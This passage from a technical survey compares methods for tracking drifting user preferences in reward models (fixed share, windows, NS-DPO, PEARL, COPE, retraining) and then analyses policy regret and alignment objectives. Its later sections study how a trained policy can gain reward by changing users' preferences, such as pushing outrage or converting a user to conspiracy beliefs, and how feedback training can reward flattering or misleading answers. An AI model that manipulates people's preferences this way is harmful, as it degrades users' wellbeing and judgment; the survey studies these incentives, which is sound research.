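With only one of them, or with just a Condorcet winner, it is impossible in general. The proof uses three options and a user who flips a fair coin before each round to decide between two sets of preferences. With heads, option 1 always beats option 3, and option 2 is almost level with both. With tails, options 1 and 3 swap places. Option 2 is never far behind the winner, so it is safe and no significant shift ever happens. But the two sets of preferences cancel out, so the result of every comparison is like a fair coin flip and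 the system can't identify the safe option. For any algorithm, some arrangement of the three options leads to a regret of at least T/8.

Reward models built on the Bradley-Terry formula satisfy both conditions. Kleine Buening and Saha note that this is true of models that give each option one score and in which the chance of winning rises with the difference in scores. Real users' preferences may not satisfy either condition, however, and a model that assigns scores can't show this by itself.

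The developer can also choose a different standard. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, measure regret relative to the option that does best on average against all the others. This lets them track significant shifts without any condition on the preferences, but the regret grows faster with time. The option with the best average may also be nobody's favourite, like the medium-length answer in the first section.

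They also identify a middle case, in which the winner must beat every rival by at least as much as any other option would. In this case, an algorithm can adapt to the number of approximate winner changes, which excludes changes that leave some option close enough to the winner throughout.

The table below gives the orders of regret for ten options, 10,000 rounds and five changes of the relevant kind. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only the rough scale. The maximum possible regret is 5,000 against the Condorcet winner and 9,000 under the Borda standard in the last row.

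| What preferences must satisfy | What counts as a change | Must the system know the number of changes? | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner | Any switch in preferences | Yes | √(SKT) | 707 |
| A Condorcet winner | A new winner | No | K√(ST) | 2,236 |
| Both transitivity and the triangle inequality | A significant shift | No | √(KLT) | 707 |
| The winner has the largest margin over every rival | An approximate change of winner | No | S^(1/3) K^(2/3) T^(2/3) | 3,685 |
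| Nothing, using the Borda standard | A significant shift in average wins | No | L^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 1,710 |

All these results assume a fixed list of options, which suits a choice between ten styles, but a chatbot writes new responses to every prompt. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows the options to change every round. It describes each option by a list of features, such as length and warmth, and assumes that the option's value is a weighted sum of those features. The weights represent the user's preferences and may drift.

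The algorithm divides time into blocks and starts afresh in each one, treating any drift within a block as a small error in a fixed model. The block length must balance the data lost at each restart against the error that builds up within a block. With the best block length, the regret is of order T^(2/3) P^(1/3), where P is the total distance the weights move. To set this length, the developer must either know P in advance or add another layer that learns it, which increases the regret somewhat. The user must also give each response a numerical score, so the result doesn't directly cover a system that learns from comparisons.

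## Comparing switching experts with other ways of forgetting old data

The last algorithm in the previous section handles drift by restarting in every block. Many alternatives to switching experts similarly keep a single model and limit how much old data can influence it. They differ in what information they keep.

| Method | What it stores | What it forgets | What the developer must tune | Change it suits |
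|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching experts | Several reward models and their weights | Nothing, though unused experts lose weight | The pool and the switching rate | Sudden or returning change between preferences in the pool |
| Sliding window | The most recent comparisons | Everything older | The length of the window | Sudden change to an unfamiliar preference, with plenty of labels |
| Discounting | All comparisons, with their dates | Everything, gradually | The discount rate | Gradual change |
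| Selective forgetting | One model and a record of how certain it is | Certainty about features where predictions fail | How fast certainty falls and how much to explore | Partial change |
| Updated user embeddings | A short list of numbers per user and a shared model | Whatever new feedback overwrites | Learning rates | Change in individual users of a shared model |
| Retraining | The whole dataset | Whatever the developer leaves out | When to retrain, and on which data | Rare, lasting change |

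### Sliding windows and discounting

A sliding window fits the reward model to the last w comparisons and ignores the rest. Discounting keeps every comparison but multiplies its loss by γ raised to the power of its age, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight by the time 14 more have arrived.

Both methods trade speed against accuracy. When a preference reverses completely, a model with a window of w comparisons changes its ranking after about w/2 new comparisons, once the new choices outnumber the old ones, so a shorter window adapts faster. But a model fitted to fewer comparisons is also more affected by their random variation, which adds about d/(2w) nats to its loss on each comparison, where d is the number of weights the model learns.

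A model with a single weight for length is enough for the user with the exam. If it uses a window of 20 comparisons or a discount factor of γ = 0.95, its total loss is roughly 20 nats higher than the loss from switching experts once at the right moment. Fixed share with the best switching rate loses at most 8.1 nats more than that single switch.

The gap grows with the complexity of the model. If a 90% preference reverses every s comparisons, the best window is about √(sd) comparisons long, and each reversal then adds about √(sd) nats. With ten weights and a reversal every 100 comparisons, that is 32 nats, while a perfect predictor gains only 37 nats over a coin flip in the same time. Fixed share with eight experts adds about 8 nats per reversal. (These are rough figures, and they assume that the pool contains an expert for each preference.)

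Fixed share does better here because its experts are already trained, so it only has to identify the right one. A windowed model has to learn the new preference from the user's choices, but this is an advantage when no expert in the pool fits. For example, a windowed model with a weight for citations would learn a new taste for sources within about one window.

Neither method can forget one preference and keep another. Suppose a user's preference for length changes but their dislike of factual errors does not, and one comparison in ten involves a factual error. After 500 comparisons, the user has rejected about 50 errors, but a window of 50 comparisons contains only about five of them. The model may then lose what it had learned about the user's dislike of errors.

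A developer can also include windowed and discounted models in the pool of experts. With six experts and α = 0.004, fixed share's total loss over 1,000 comparisons is at most 5.8 nats higher than that of the best single expert. The developer then doesn't have to find the right window in advance, but does have to update each model separately.

### NS-DPO: discounting old comparisons in training

Son and colleagues apply discounting to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons directly. Their method, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, divides the data into time steps and gives each comparison from step t the weight

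γ^(T−t−1),

where T is the present step. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1. The same weights work for an ordinary reward model, and they add almost nothing to the computation.

Discounting matters most when the change is recent. Suppose the data cover 100 steps evenly and the preference changes at step 81. Only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preference, so ordinary training mostly learns the old one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, those comparisons get 65% of the total weight.

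Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified language model, in which the log-probability of a response depends linearly on d features. If θ_t is the best set of parameters at step t, they assume that

‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B,

and that the developer knows B. This limits the total drift but allows it to happen all at once. They set γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), so a larger B means faster forgetting. With n comparisons, the regret is then of order

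d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Regret here is the difference in expected reward, at the present step, between the best language model and the trained one. It isn't a total over time, so it can't be compared directly with the bounds for fixed share.

This bound shrinks slowly. Halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas the usual rate for fixed preferences, n^(−1/2), takes four times as many. It also shrinks only if B stays the same. If preferences drift at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to the length of the record, and the bound grows too. The proof requires comparisons from every time step and data that cover the kinds of response the best model would give.

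In practice, γ seems to need less careful tuning than the theory suggests. Son and colleagues simulated a preference with eight parameters that stayed constant for 33 steps, rotated for 33 and then stayed constant again. Their formula gives a γ of about 0.94, but accuracy remained above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window reached similar accuracy, though it trained more slowly and was more sensitive to its setting. It did best with a window of 33 steps, the length of the final stable period.

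They also tested NS-DPO on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2-7b-chat, using existing datasets to which they added preference changes. In one test, survey answers shifted gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO got more than 60% of the final preferences right, and standard DPO about 55%. In another, the labels came from one public reward model before the change and a different one afterwards. NS-DPO led by as much as 20 points when the change came late and reversed nearly all the labels, but did about as well as standard DPO when it reversed 70% or fewer. The two methods also did equally well when nothing changed.

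That last result may not carry over to individual users. With γ = 0.95 and 100 steps, discounted data are about as informative as 39 steps of undiscounted data, so 10,000 comparisons are still worth nearly 4,000. A reward model for one user with 50 comparisons would have far less data to spare. In the tests that moved from a helpfulness score to a safety score, Son and colleagues also calculated γ from the date of the sudden change, which they had chosen themselves. A developer usually wouldn't know it.

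One alternative is to write the time step into each prompt and train with standard DPO. When tested, this barely helped, probably because the present step never appears in the training data and the model has to extrapolate the trend.

*Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) makes use of the weekly cycle. It divides the week into 35 periods and trains a network that takes the period as input and generates the parameters of a preference model. On a Monday morning, the system can return to what people wanted on earlier Monday mornings without detecting a change or discarding any data. The paper reports higher total rewards than competing methods on recommendation data with clicks as feedback. This approach suits preferences that recur at particular times of the week, but it can't anticipate changes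 such as a new job.

### PEARL: forgetting only where predictions fail

Discounting treats all old knowledge as equally unreliable. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, argue that this is wasteful, because a user who starts to prefer detailed answers still wants accurate ones. Their system shows a user one of several responses, and the user rates it. A small neural network represents the user and the response as 128 features and uses them to predict the rating.

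The system also records how much it has learned about each direction, meaning each combination of features. In standard methods, every rating lowers the uncertainty in its direction and nothing raises it again. After a change of preference, such a system is confidently wrong and has stopped exploring alternatives. PEARL works as follows:

1. It shows the response with the highest value of predicted rating + 4 · ε · σ, where σ is the uncertainty about that response and ε is a running average of the prediction errors for that user.
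2. When the rating arrives, it lowers the uncertainty in that response's direction, as usual.
3. If the prediction error is larger than ε, it adds uncertainty back in the same direction, in proportion to the square of the error. A cap keeps the uncertainty from exceeding its level before any data arrived.
4. It changes ε to 0.3 times its old value plus 0.7 times the latest error.

Step 3 is the selective part. If preferences have changed in s of d directions, and the system's estimates were equally certain in all d, uniform discounting has to add d/s times as much total uncertainty as step 3 to have the same effect in the directions that changed. For five changed directions out of 128, that is about 26 times as much.

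PEARL combines selective forgetting with a sliding window. Every 1,000 interactions, it retrains its network on at most the 2,000 most recent ratings.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested it on the PRISM ratings. They trained the network on half the data, then reversed all the ratings of some users, so that the best response became the worst. With half the users reversed, the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

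| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Resetting all uncertainty when errors are high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without step 3 | 0.616 |
| Discounting by 0.1% per rating | 0.614 |
| Greedy selection (always the highest predicted rating) | 0.601 |
| Discounting by 1% per rating | 0.581 |
| Sliding window, best of three lengths | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| No updates after the change | 0.541 |

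PEARL scores 4.0 points higher than greedy selection and about 3 to 10 points higher than discounting and windows, where a point is a hundredth of the scale. When no one's preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and greedy selection 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest single gain in the table comes from updating the model at all, which puts greedy selection 6 points above a model without updates.

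These results support selective forgetting less strongly than they appear to. Resetting all uncertainty is completely unselective, yet it comes within 2 points of PEARL. The sliding windows held between 200 and 1,000 ratings from the whole population, which is less than one rating per user on average. A separate window for each user might do much better. The reversal also changed everything an affected user liked, so the experiment didn't test the partial change that Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy designed the method to handle.

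The results also come from the tenth pass through the same interactions. After the first pass, PEARL led greedy selection by only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. At that stage, greedy selection was 1.3 points ahead with a quarter of the users reversed, and PEARL was 4.7 points ahead with three quarters reversed. Real users don't repeat the same interaction ten times, so the first pass better indicates what such a system would gain in use.

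### What a one-interaction detection delay means

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also state that PEARL has a "one-interaction detection delay". This does not contradict the previous section's limit of about 20 comparisons for a 70% preference when false alarms are 1,000 comparisons apart, because the two figures measure different things.

PEARL's figure describes the running average ε. Suppose that after a change every prediction error is at least δ. After j interactions, ε is then at least

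δ · (1 − 0.3^j),

which is 0.7δ after the first. The paper counts a change as detected once this lower limit reaches δ/2, so one interaction is enough. The calculation reflects the weight of 0.7 on the latest error, and any weight of 0.5 or more would give the same delay.

The system does not distinguish a change in preference from an accident. If a user's average error is 0.1 and the next error is 0.6, ε rises to 0.45 whether their preference changed or they pressed the wrong button. The system does not limit how often this happens, and step 3 takes effect in about 40% of interactions.

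False signals do little harm in PEARL because they only lead to some extra exploration. The exact speed of detection hardly matters either. Putting a weight of 0.3 on the latest error doubles the calculated delay to two interactions, but the average rating fell by only 0.1 points. A developer who wants an alarm that pauses training or triggers a question to the user should use a method with a known false-alarm rate, such as CUSUM.

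### COPE: updating a short description of each user

*COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) stores each user's preferences as an embedding, a list of numbers that the system places in front of the prompt as if it were ten extra words. For the language model in the main experiments, each user's embedding has about 20,000 numbers, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's size.

After each round of conversations, the system adjusts the embeddings so that the model better predicts users' written comments and scores. It also trains the shared language model to write responses that score well. Many users give no feedback in a round, so the model predicts their scores. Excluding ties, the model and the user ranked pairs of responses the same way 73% of the time.

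COPE has no explicit rule for forgetting. New feedback gradually overwrites the old preference, at a speed that depends on the learning rate. The system keeps no earlier version of an embedding, so it has to learn a returning preference again unless the developer saves copies. The predicted scores are also a risk because they still reflect the old preference until the user comments on the change, and the system trains towards that preference in the meantime.

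Cao and colleagues tested recovery by giving the embeddings of 128 simulated users to 128 different simulated users after 51 interactions. The personalisation score dipped slightly, then recovered and kept improving, while the responses stayed as complete as before. In a harder test, they gave 64 embeddings to users interested in entirely different topics. The personalisation and completeness scores both dropped at first, then rose again with training.

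The paper plots these recoveries as curves but gives no numbers, and the tests include no competing method. A version that started the new users with blank embeddings would have shown whether keeping the old ones helped or hurt. Some of the recovery may come from the shared model, which had already learned to personalise its responses. In the main experiment, where preferences didn't change, COPE scored 4.69 out of 10 when users gave feedback half the time, compared with 2.36 for the untrained model. A similarly trained version that used written user profiles instead of embeddings scored 4.47, so most of that gain doesn't depend on the embeddings.

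### Retraining

The most direct response to a change in preferences is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes changes to a model's weights as the slowest form of feedback in an AI system, and notes that training on human feedback takes substantial computing power.

The compute needed for retraining depends on which parts of the model the developer retrains. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment. Retraining a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 10,000 comparisons between 500-token responses therefore takes roughly an hour on one modern data-centre GPU. Doing this every month is practical for one model of a whole population, but not for a separate model of each of a million users. If the developer freezes the large model and stores its features, fitting a new output layer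 takes seconds.

The language model also has to follow the new reward model, and tuning it usually takes much longer because tuning requires generating and scoring new responses. The same is true when a tracker switches experts. In both cases, the developer can avoid tuning by generating several responses and showing the one with the highest score.

Retraining helps only if the new labels reflect a new preference. In the kidney-allocation study, Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on that person's later sessions. Among the 153 people who were least consistent both in their repeated answers and in the models fitted to them, errors clearly increased with time since training for three of the four sessions used. These models seem to go out of date, but Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the instability came from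 changes of mind and how much from random answering. They recommend giving recent data more weight if people have changed their minds, and using training methods that tolerate noisy labels if the answers are random. Discounting older answers in the second case would throw away useful data.

### The missing comparison

No one seems to have published a direct test of fixed share or a hidden-Markov tracker on reward models with real preference change. The tests of NS-DPO, PEARL and COPE all simulate the change, and none includes fixed share as a baseline, so they can't show whether switching experts would have done better or worse. Recent work that combines several experts tends to address a different problem. *PrefMoE* (2026), for example, combines several expert components in one reward model, but their weights depend on the behaviour being scored, not on when the person judged it.

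The simulated changes are also more drastic than the partial ones people reported in the HorizonBench study. NS-DPO's largest gains came when nearly all the labels reversed, and PEARL's test reversed all of the affected users' ratings. Smaller changes leave more of the old data useful, so forgetting it helps less.

The data from Keswani and colleagues would allow a first comparison. A researcher could replay each participant's choices in order and add up the log loss of fixed share, a sliding window, a discounted model and a single model trained on everything so far. The experts for fixed share could come from other participants. The test would cover only two weeks and one kind of decision, but it would use real changes in people's preferences.

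### Choosing a method

Until someone runs a comparison of this kind, the only basis for choosing a method is how it works and how it performs in simulations. In the table, "few" labels means up to about a hundred per user.

| Type of change | Labels available | Cost of retraining | Recommended method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only inconsistent answers | Any number | Any | One reward model trained on all the data, with a method that tolerates noise |
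| Sudden, between preferences in the pool | Few | Any | Fixed share |
| Returning, with no fixed schedule | Few | Any | Fixed share, keeping the old experts |
| Returning, following the clock or calendar | Many, over several cycles | Any | One model that receives the time as input |
| Gradual, across a population | Thousands, with dates | Low enough to retrain regularly | Discounting, as in NS-DPO |
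| Sudden and lasting, to an unfamiliar preference | Hundreds since the change | Low | Retrain on the new data and add the result to the pool |
| Sudden and lasting, to an unfamiliar preference | Few, with written comments | High | Updated user embeddings, or written hypotheses as in HyperTrace |
| Partial, limited to known topics | Few per topic | Any | Sleeping experts, with a share step within each topic |
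| Partial, in unknown features | Ratings from many users | High for the language model, low for a small model that selects responses | Selective forgetting, after a test against simple resets |
| Unclear or mixed | Any number | Low | Fixed share over a pool that includes windowed and discounted models |

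## Why low regret does not show that the system left preferences alone

Fixed share, sliding windows and retraining each treat a change in preferences the same way whether it came from a new job or from the system's own responses. A system that changes what its users want, and then gives them what they now want, can have low regret throughout, so good tracking can hide the system's influence on their preferences.

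### The tracker and the policy

The tracker predicts which response a user will pick. The user sees only the output of the policy, a language model or recommender that developers tune on the tracker's scores. Induced drift, which is preference change caused by the system's behaviour, therefore happens through the policy.

The fixed-share bound limits the tracker's regret even if the policy shaped the labels. But the tracker's loss and the experts' losses are all calculated from those same labels. Nobody observes the picks the user would have made under a different policy, so no expert's loss can reflect them.

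Influencing users can make the tracker look better. If a user picks sensational answers over sober ones 60% of the time, a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.67 nats per comparison. If the policy's responses raise that rate to 95%, the loss falls to 0.20. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can become more accurate either by predicting its users better or by changing them to be more predictable. The accuracy figure alone does not distinguish between the two.

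Retraining can strengthen the effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a loop in which a model's outputs shape people's preferences, those preferences determine which outputs developers keep, and developers train the next model on those outputs. It also describes earlier work in which people's preferences stay fixed but tuning the policy corrupts the reward model's estimate of them. Rising scores could therefore come from better responses, changes in users' preferences or a worse reward model.

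### One exposure to outrage

Suppose a calm user rates calm content 0.6 and outrage 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing outrage once permanently lowers these ratings to 0.2 for calm content and 0.5 for outrage. The system shows outrage for 100 rounds.

| Choice | Total on the ratings the user ended up with | Total if the system had made this choice from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Always outrage (what the system did) | 0.7 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.2 | 50.2 |
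| Always calm | 0.6 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.4 | 100 × 0.6 = 60.0 |

The system showed outrage in every round, which was the better choice given the ratings that actually arose. Outrage rated 0.7 against 0.6 for calm content in the first round, and 0.5 against 0.2 in every later round. Static, switching, adaptive and dynamic regret are therefore all zero. Yet the system's total rating was 9.8 lower than if it had always shown calm content, and each further round widens the gap by 0.1.

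A system that learns from comparisons would be even less likely to detect that both scores have fallen, because comparisons reveal only the gap between them. Here the gap in favour of outrage grows from 0.1 to 0.3, so the user appears to like outrage more. If the system scores everything relative to calm content, showing outrage for 100 rounds gives a total of 0.1 + 99 × 0.3, or 29.8, while showing calm content gives 0.

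### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a measure that includes the user's reaction. Let f_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the loss in round t, which may depend on everything the system has shown so far. If X_1, X_2, … are the system's actual choices, then

standard regret = Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_(t−1), y)

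policy regret = Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

If the system chooses at random, both formulas use its average loss. In standard regret, the alternative y replaces only the latest choice, so the rating comes from a user who has reacted to the system's actual earlier choices. In policy regret, y replaces every choice so far. With loss defined as 1 minus the rating, the outrage system has a standard regret of 0 and a policy regret of 9.8.

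A system can also have low standard regret because it made the alternatives worse. Suppose that after seeing a certain response, a user hates whatever comes next. If the system keeps showing that response, it loses 1 in every round, but any alternative would lose 1 too, so its regret stops growing. Arora and colleagues write that such an algorithm "is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

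Policy regret is harder to keep low. An algorithm succeeds if its regret is sublinear, meaning that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this when the user's memory is unlimited. Any algorithm has some option y that it shows in the first round with probability p above zero. A user could be unhappy forever if the first response was y, and content forever if it was anything else. The algorithm's expected loss is then about p per round, while always showing a different option would lose nothing. With two options, p is at least 50% for one of them.

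More feedback wouldn't help, because the system makes its mistake in the first round, before it has any warning, and can't undo it. After that round, every option has the same loss, so even a system that could see all the losses would learn nothing from them.

The result changes if the user reacts only to the latest m choices. The system can then work in batches:

1. It picks one option and shows it for τ rounds in a row, where τ is larger than m.
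2. After the first m rounds, the user's reaction no longer depends on earlier batches. The remaining rounds show how the user responds to this option alone.
3. The system passes the average loss of the batch to an ordinary bandit algorithm, which treats it as one round and picks the option for the next batch.

If the ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret over T rounds is at most

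τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret between batches, the second covers the m rounds at the start of each batch, and the third covers an incomplete batch at the end. With a standard bandit algorithm and a suitable τ, the total is of order T^(2/3). A similar bound holds for the policy-regret version of switching regret, which compares the algorithm with sequences that switch options a limited number of times.

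This guarantee requires a lot of data. With two kinds of content, a memory of ten rounds and the best batch length, the bound is still about 0.41 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.09 after a million. The calm user's policy regret is 0.1 per round, so the bound after 10,000 rounds is too loose to rule it out. Batching also requires the system to show each option many times in a row, which is reasonable only if the effects wear off.

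*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that later work proved the order T^(2/3) is the best possible for bandits. It also shows that standard regret can be high when policy regret is low. For example, a user might give 0.5 to a third response in a row in the same style, 1 to a change of style after two responses in the same style, and 0 to any response if the previous two differed in style. Over 100 rounds, always using one style earns about 50, and no strategy does noticeably better, so policy regret is low. But given the same history, the other style would seem to earn 1 in every round, so standard regret is about 50.

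Standard regret and policy regret agree when both sides are learning algorithms that have low standard regret and whose behaviour depends only slightly on the last few moves. A person whose preferences change after one exposure doesn't meet the second condition. The result also uses a version of policy regret that replaces only the last m choices, so it leaves out lasting effects of earlier ones.

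### How long the effects last

Whether policy regret can be kept low depends on how long the effects of past responses last, and for people this probably varies with the kind of preference. A taste for short answers may return after a few days of long ones, but a new political conviction may never fade. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that preferences have several layers. Hunger and arousal briefly change what people want, while commitments and values can last for years. Choosing something can also make a person value it more, especially if their initial preference was weak.

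*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023) studies a case in between, where a user's interest in each item depends on their past choices, with older choices counting less. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the effective memory is 1/(1 − γ), or 20 choices. Agarwal and Brown prove that a recommender can have sublinear regret in several versions of this setting, but only relative to restricted targets. They also assume that the recommender knows γ and that every item always keeps some appeal to the user.

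Low regret in the model doesn't mean the recommender left the user's tastes alone. When the user's memory is long but fades, and users come to like what is familiar, the algorithm can achieve low regret against almost any mix of items. The user wouldn't initially choose many of those mixes from any menu, so the recommender can reach them only by changing the user's tastes.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still assumes that the other side reacts only to the last m policies. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but requires the total size of the reaction to grow no faster than √T. The calm user breaks this condition as well, because a permanent drop in ratings adds up in proportion to T. A developer therefore shouldn't expect any algorithm to guarantee low policy regret when preferences may change permanently.

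### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Low policy regret wouldn't show that the system left preferences alone either. Suppose another user rates calm content 0.6 and outrage 0.3, but after one exposure to outrage rates them 0.2 and 0.9. Showing outrage for 100 rounds earns 89.4, compared with 60 for calm content. The policy regret is zero, yet the user now loves something they used to dislike. Policy regret compares totals of the ratings the user gives at the time, so it gives the later ratings the same authority as the earlier ones.

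Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a framework that makes this choice explicit. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the usual model of an agent that takes actions, moves between states and collects rewards. Their Dynamic Reward MDP adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their judgment. It consists of:

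- the possible states s of the world
- the possible cognitive states θ
- the actions a available to the AI
- the probability of each next pair (s′, θ′), given s, θ and a
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state.

The same action can therefore have different rewards depending on which θ is used to evaluate it. If no single policy is best under every reachable θ, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. Someone then has to decide which θ should count, and better data about the person wouldn't settle that.

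Under their definitions, a policy influences a person if it leads to a different distribution of cognitive states over time than doing nothing would. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing them the first time has a reward of −100. After that he believes them, and each further showing has a reward of 100.

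### How far ahead the policy plans

The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards a policy's training takes into account. Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of lengthening it.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes 20 messages, a policy trained on 10-message conversations can't learn to do it.

A longer horizon also gives influence more time to increase total reward. Over two steps, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist yields the same total reward as leaving him alone, and over three or more it yields a higher one. A theorem generalises this to cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, and the horizon is long enough, a policy that maximises the person's rewards as they arise will cause the change.

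But a longer horizon can also reveal harms. Clickbait raises engagement now and reduces trust later, so a policy that maximizes only immediate clicks will recommend it, while one that maximizes engagement over a longer period may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The calm user's case resembles the clickbait case. A policy with a one-round horizon shows outrage, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. A policy with a 100-round horizon shows calm content, at least until the last round. Lengthening the horizon helps only if the system collects ratings. If it collects scores relative to calm content instead, outrage scores higher at every horizon.

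### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose preferences count. The last column of the table applies each objective to the calm user over 100 rounds, with calm content as the inaction policy.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness | Result for the calm user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences | Always outrage |
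| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving those preferences | Always outrage |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please | Calm for 99 rounds, then outrage |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Ignores later harm | Always outrage |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May permit little except inaction | Always calm |
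| Final reward | The person's at the end | Accepts any influence the person ends up approving | Always calm |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice | Always outrage, for either set of ratings |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable cognitive state | May permit only inaction | Always outrage |

**Initial preferences.** Holding the AI to what the person wanted at the start can prevent healthy change, even though it seems to remove any reason to change the person's preferences. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's first preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the client would otherwise have come to question. Holding the AI to initial preferences can also cause change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life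 once he had it. An AI that serves the initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there. The calm user suffers in a similar way, since outrage has the higher initial rating.

The natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences that would have developed without the AI, but lock-in still happens if those preferences include the wish to be a poet.

**Current preferences.** Real-time reward scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. It is the objective closest to that of recommenders trained for long-term engagement, and it favours converting Bob. Oddly, showing the calm user outrage in the last round adds 0.1, because the drop in later ratings falls outside the 100 rounds.

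Under myopic reward, the system gains nothing from making the user easier to please later, but this approach still allows clickbait and makes the system less capable. Constrained real-time reward forbids all influence on the user. In most of the paper's examples, only inaction satisfies this constraint, and a tutor or therapist that is not allowed to change anyone is of little use.

The argument for scoring an AI by a person's final preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight. But if the AI can influence those preferences, it can justify almost anything. In Bob's case, the best policy is to convert him, even at a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues consider standard training on human feedback similar to this objective, because people compare responses after reading them. A response can then win by flattering or misleading the reader.

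**Privileged preferences.** A developer might decide that the right preferences are the ones a person has in a particular cognitive state, such as being well informed and free of bias. If that is correct, the objective works as intended. But the developer has to defend the choice, and satisfying the chosen preferences can still move the person away from them, as with the poet.

ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to the preferences in every reachable cognitive state, so it doesn't have to choose among those states. Of the accepted policies, it looks for one that no other policy improves on for all of the states. In Bob's case, that leaves only inaction. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, and argue that systems can't avoid influencing people anyway.

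But ParetoUD isn't always cautious. The calm user prefers outrage to calm content both before and after the change, and so approves of showing it every time in both cognitive states. The user's experience still falls from 0.6 to 0.5 per round. To call that a loss, we have to assume that a rating of 0.5 means the same from the soured user as from the calm one.

Using a tracker doesn't determine which of these objectives a system pursues. If developers freeze the tracker's scores and train a policy on long conversations, the objective resembles initial reward. If the scores update during those conversations, it resembles real-time reward. If the policy considers only the next response, it resembles myopic reward. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that personalised assistants still assume stable preferences when they take the user's currently inferred preferences as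 their target. Frequent updates don't prevent lock-in, because, as Carroll and colleagues note, someone locked into a preference may express it again when the developer retrains the reward model.

### Does a short-sighted tracker have any reason to influence people?

A policy trained on a tracker's scores can acquire an incentive to make people's later picks easier to predict. The tracker itself has no such incentive, because it only predicts the next comparison.

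The user who rates calm content 0.6 and outrage 0.3 would rate them 0.2 and 0.9 after one exposure to outrage. If the scores stay frozen, outrage brings a reward of 0.3 per round, which is always less than the 0.6 for calm content. If the tracker detects the change immediately, three rounds of outrage bring a total of 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9, or 2.1, compared with 1.8 for calm content. Accurate tracking therefore rewards the policy for changing the user's preferences. With a detection lag of 16 rounds, outrage still has the higher total from the 35th round onwards. The policy can learn this strategy only if its training includes real or simulated users who react to what they are shown, and if it counts rewards over enough rounds.

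Selection between systems can have the same effect, even if each one is short-sighted. Suppose a developer runs five versions on separate groups of users and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. This favours versions whose users have become easier to predict or please. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it weren't there, and they found in simulations that an outer training loop of this kind can reveal such an incentive. Mixing several trackers on the same user's labels doesn't create this problem, because all of them face the same picks and none gains from having changed those picks.

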